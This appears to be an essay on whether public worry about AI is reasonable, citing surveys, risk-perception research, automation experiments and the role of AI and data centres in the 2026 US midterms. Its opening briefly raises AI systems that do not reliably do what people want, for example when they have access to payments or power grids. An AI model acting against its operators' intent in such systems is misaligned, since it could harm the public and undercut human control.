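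A chatbot's inability to write a good letter doesn't make a severe risk more likely. But its failures show that developers can't yet make AI reliably do what people want, which could matter a great deal in a system with access to a bank's payments or a power grid. An unhelpful chatbot is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe, and in some cases it is slight evidence of danger.

### Is public worry reasonable?

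People may have good reasons to worry about AI even if they find it only modestly useful. Kasperson et al. (1988) explain that technical experts usually calculate a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the harm. By that method, a certain loss of 1,000 jobs is as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could be catastrophic. These concerns are sensible, since society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one enormous loss.

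AI does badly on most of these measures. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway, and that he had no control over what happened. Refusing to use a chatbot would not keep those trucks off the road.

People can also reasonably rely on what others know when their own experience can't settle the question. The heads of the main AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. The executives may have mixed motives, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, but companies rarely ask for limits on their own work.

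Some of the worry is still second-hand and poorly informed. Theusch himself mentioned the film *Terminator*. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or copying the human brain. Most overestimated how many industrial robots their country had, yet 66% said that AI would reduce the number of jobs. In Arntz and colleagues' randomized experiment, giving people scientific evidence about automation reduced their concerns, although the effect depended on what they already believed.

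People's most severe fears about AI also seem to have little effect on their priorities. Hashim and colleagues report that in a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called that outcome almost certain. A month later, only 3% of voters called AI the country's most important problem. Most people who say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity therefore seem to consider another problem more important. They may be expressing strong dislike of AI rather than making a forecast, or they may doubt that any politician could prevent it.

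People whose worries about AI are second-hand may still be right. Most people who worry about climate change, for example, rely on other people's measurements of ocean temperatures. A more serious problem with second-hand worry is that people who get their fears from the news may worry about whichever danger is in the headlines. A survey respondent who knows nothing about how chatbots work may be right that AI is dangerous, but their answer adds little evidence that it is.

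Not all of the public's concerns come from films or headlines. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin that people worried in written survey answers that children who hand their thinking to AI would lose curiosity, creativity and the ability to solve problems. Many parents can judge this for themselves by watching a teenager do homework.

### From worry to support for regulation

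If AI's dangers seem too distant for people to act on, forecasts with earlier dates should prompt them to act. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and they gave the fourth group no date. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would disappear, and gave their views on several policies.

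*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that reading a forecast slightly increased concern about job losses when the researchers combined the three groups that read one. Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern further, and the forecasts didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning about the next few years.

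More personal evidence seems to have a larger effect. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that changing workers' beliefs about their own risk of losing their job to automation changed their policy preferences and their plans at work. In an experiment by Anelli and others, cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos increased support for a tax on automation and for regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. An insurance worker may learn more from watching AI check a policy than from reading an expert forecast that it will do so in 2030.

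People can also change their political views without fearing for themselves. The British participants who used ChatGPT were no more worried about their own jobs, but they became more supportive of progressive social policies. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to benefit from AI wanted the government to help those who wouldn't.

Battiston and colleagues compared people's stated support for political action on AI with what they did. Before reading any political message, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole study, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did so on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced political statement made people slightly less willing to sign, and the researchers think this may help explain why politicians had mostly avoided the subject.

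### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

By autumn 2026, American politicians were no longer avoiding AI risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

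Few people voted mainly on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters put the economy first, while about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, had a more visible effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 local ballot measures on the issue, all but one of which went against data centres. The CBS result is compatible with the tiny share of voters who named AI as their top issue,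 because a major factor in someone's vote need not be the most important one.

The data centre votes also show concern leading to action, but they are weak evidence about fear of AI itself. A resident may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or the view, and might have voted the same way against a warehouse. However, residents can't think of the risks from a building site at the end of their road as falling only on "a person in the world", as they can with risks forecast for 2060.

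Observers disagree about how much AI helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This judgement is more persuasive because Hashim has called President Trump's opposition to AI regulation terrible policy, and so might have been expected to give AI a larger role. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle position and argue that AI probably contributed to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

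Public concern can affect the law even if it doesn't decide elections, because politicians respond to what they think voters want. Tech and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models, though Trump would still need to sign it.
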